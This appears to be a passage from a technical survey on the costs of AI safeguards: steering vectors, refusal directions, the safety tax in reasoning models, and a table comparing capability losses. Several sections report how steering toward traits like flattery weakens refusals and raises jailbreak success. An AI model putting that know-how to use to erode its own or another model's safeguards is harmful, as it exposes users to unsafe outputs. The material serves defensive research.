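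Suppose a steering vector is (10, 2), with a curvature of 0.01 along the first number and 1 along the second. The curved part of the effect is half the curvature times the square of each number, which gives 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. The second number accounts for only 4% of the vector's squared length but 80% of this disturbance. Setting it to zero gives (10, 0), which points in nearly the same direction.

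In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 15 sharpest directions held between 1% and 5% of the squared length of ordinary steering vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing these directions from the vectors reduced the change in next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. The disturbance from the original vectors tended to grow faster over the course of an answer than the disturbance from the trimmed vectors, which fits the idea that damage accumulates as the model writes. The trimmed vectors controlled written answers better in all 25 comparisons, which covered sentiment, flattery and refusal.

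The refusal results are the most relevant to safeguards. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vectors, meant to strengthen refusal, instead lowered this to 36% to 44%, depending on the layer, while the trimmed vectors raised it to 88% to 98%. Llama 3.1 8B refused 62% without steering, 24% to 52% with the original vectors and 74% to 76% with the trimmed ones.

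These vectors may have been unusually poor to begin with. Azizi and colleagues built each one from 20 pairs of examples, whereas Raj used at least 204. They also tested 50 answers per setting and detected refusals mainly by keywords, so some of the apparent compliance could be incoherent text. In four of the refusal tests, the original vectors already made a refusal less likely at the first token of the answer, so they pointed the wrong way. Reversing them was less effective than trimming them, which gave refusal rates 23 to 38 points higher.

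### When steering for something else weakens refusals

Steering a model toward an unrelated trait may also damage a safeguard. In a March 2026 audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families toward traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreak templates.

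On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The changes were much larger with the templates, ranging from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. Steering toward flattery or openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak, so a trait's name doesn't reliably predict its effect on safety.

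The researchers attribute this to overlap with the refusal direction. The toy model from earlier sections refuses when the first number in its stream exceeds 2, and a harmful request puts the stream at (3, 1). Suppose the vector for self-awareness is (−1, 3). Adding it moves the stream to (2, 4), so the model complies, although nobody meant to change the first number. If the operator first removes the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction, leaving (0, 3), the stream moves to (3, 4) and the model still refuses.

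In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction correlated strongly with its effect on jailbreak success, with coefficients between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such correlation. Vectors pointing against the refusal direction made attacks more successful. They could also reduce false refusals, while a vector pointing along the refusal direction sharply increased them.

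Yet removing the overlap reduced the changes in attack success by only about 11% to 25% on average, so overlap with that one direction is probably not the whole cause. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. The similarity score may therefore work as a warning sign even though removing the overlap does little to fix the problem.

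In August, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, proposed a better one. Instead of assuming that the known refusal direction is to blame, they use training to find the direction whose removal from the steering vector does most to restore refusals. Two limits constrain the search. The new vector must still produce nearly the same change in the intended trait, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Whenever the search breaks one of these limits, the algorithm gives that limit more weight. (They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name.)

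They tested three traits against seven kinds of attack, three of which they had not used in training. The table gives average attack success rates:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

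Averaged for each model, the corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended change in the trait. The rate of false refusals on alarming but harmless questions rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in one experiment on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended trait weakened.

Most of the loss in safety therefore seems avoidable for these traits. But the operator has to run the search for each new vector, and the three traits in the main test respond especially well to steering. An operator who skips the search should at least repeat the jailbreak tests after adding a vector for style or personality.

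### The safety tax in reasoning models

Fine-tuning for safety has a cost of its own, the alignment tax, which researchers also call the *safety tax*. It has attracted most attention in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the fall in reasoning performance caused by safety training:

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

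$J$ is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after safety training. The tax is 6 points if a model's score falls from 80% to 74%, and zero if it rises to 82%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with larger losses of general capability. Conversely, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on reasoning examples can severely damage its safety, so a developer who does both kinds of training in turn may undo some of the earlier work at each step.

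Sun and colleagues trace the tax to conflicting gradients. At each training step, let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient. For a small step of size $\eta$, the reasoning performance lost to the safety update is approximately

$$-\eta\,(g_s \cdot g_r)$$

If the dot product is positive, the safety update helps reasoning too. If it is negative, reasoning suffers, and their remedy is to remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

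$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose the reasoning gradient $g_r$ is (1, 0), the safety gradient $g_s$ is (−1, 2) and the step size is 0.1. The dot product is −1, so the safety update lowers reasoning performance by 0.1. The corrected gradient, (0, 2), leaves reasoning performance unchanged to a first approximation but improves safety slightly less. Sun and colleagues limit this loss of safety by choosing reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient.

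They report that models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing general reasoning ability. But the guarantee behind this result holds only for small steps and covers only abilities represented in the reasoning data. If the data contain maths and programming but no translation, the formula doesn't prevent safety training from damaging translation. Circuit breakers have a similar limitation, since their loss discourages changes to activations only on the kinds of ordinary text used in training.

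Other groups change the training examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax* reviews work that found a better tradeoff between safety and capability when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains the model on safety reasoning it generates itself, instead of on answers from a larger model whose style may differ. On the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), this gave better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning ability and much less training time.

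These findings don't establish whether fine-tuning or steering reduces general capability more. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced it by 3.8 points on Llama 3 8B and 0.4 on Qwen3 4B, while steering with contrastive activation addition reduced it by 8.6 and 9.4. But they ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, so the comparison doesn't cover reasoning, where the safety tax has caused the most concern.

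### Costs by place

Only the first four rows of the table below can be compared directly, because they come from the same models and tests. Their two figures are for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B. A dagger (†) marks a result that can't be compared with any other row, because its models or tests differ.

| Place | Safeguard | Loss of capability | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Fine-tuning with LoRA | 3.8 and 0.4 points | Knowledge, reasoning and instruction following |
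| Single neurons | CANS | 3.6 and 1.1 points | The same |
| Single neurons | SN-Tune | 2.1 and 0.4 points | The same |
| Direction added to every request | Contrastive activation addition | 8.6 and 9.4 points | The same |
| Whole network, reasoning models | Safety fine-tuning | Larger losses with better safety† | General capability of one model, with two safety datasets |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | Auto Steer | 17.8 and 12.1 points† | Knowledge, in Llama models steered for style |
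| Direction with a limit on drift | Activation capping | No overall loss† | Four tests, on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Selected weights, repaired | Safe LoRA | 2 and 24 points† | School maths, in two separate studies |
| Attention heads | None tested | Unknown | Only the effect of disabling heads |
| Middle layers, frozen | SPPFT | Little or none† | The customer's own task |
| Activations, read only | Probes | None in the answers, though false alarms block some harmless requests† | Real traffic and test prompts |
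| Internal representations | Circuit breakers | 0.05 and 0.07 out of 10† | Conversation quality, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Internal representations | Latent adversarial training | 2.5 points† | Knowledge, on Llama 3 8B |
| Weights trained against tampering | TAR | 10.6 points† | Knowledge of other subjects, on Llama 3 8B |
| Training data | Filtering | None noticeable† | Unrelated abilities, on models with 6.9 billion parameters |
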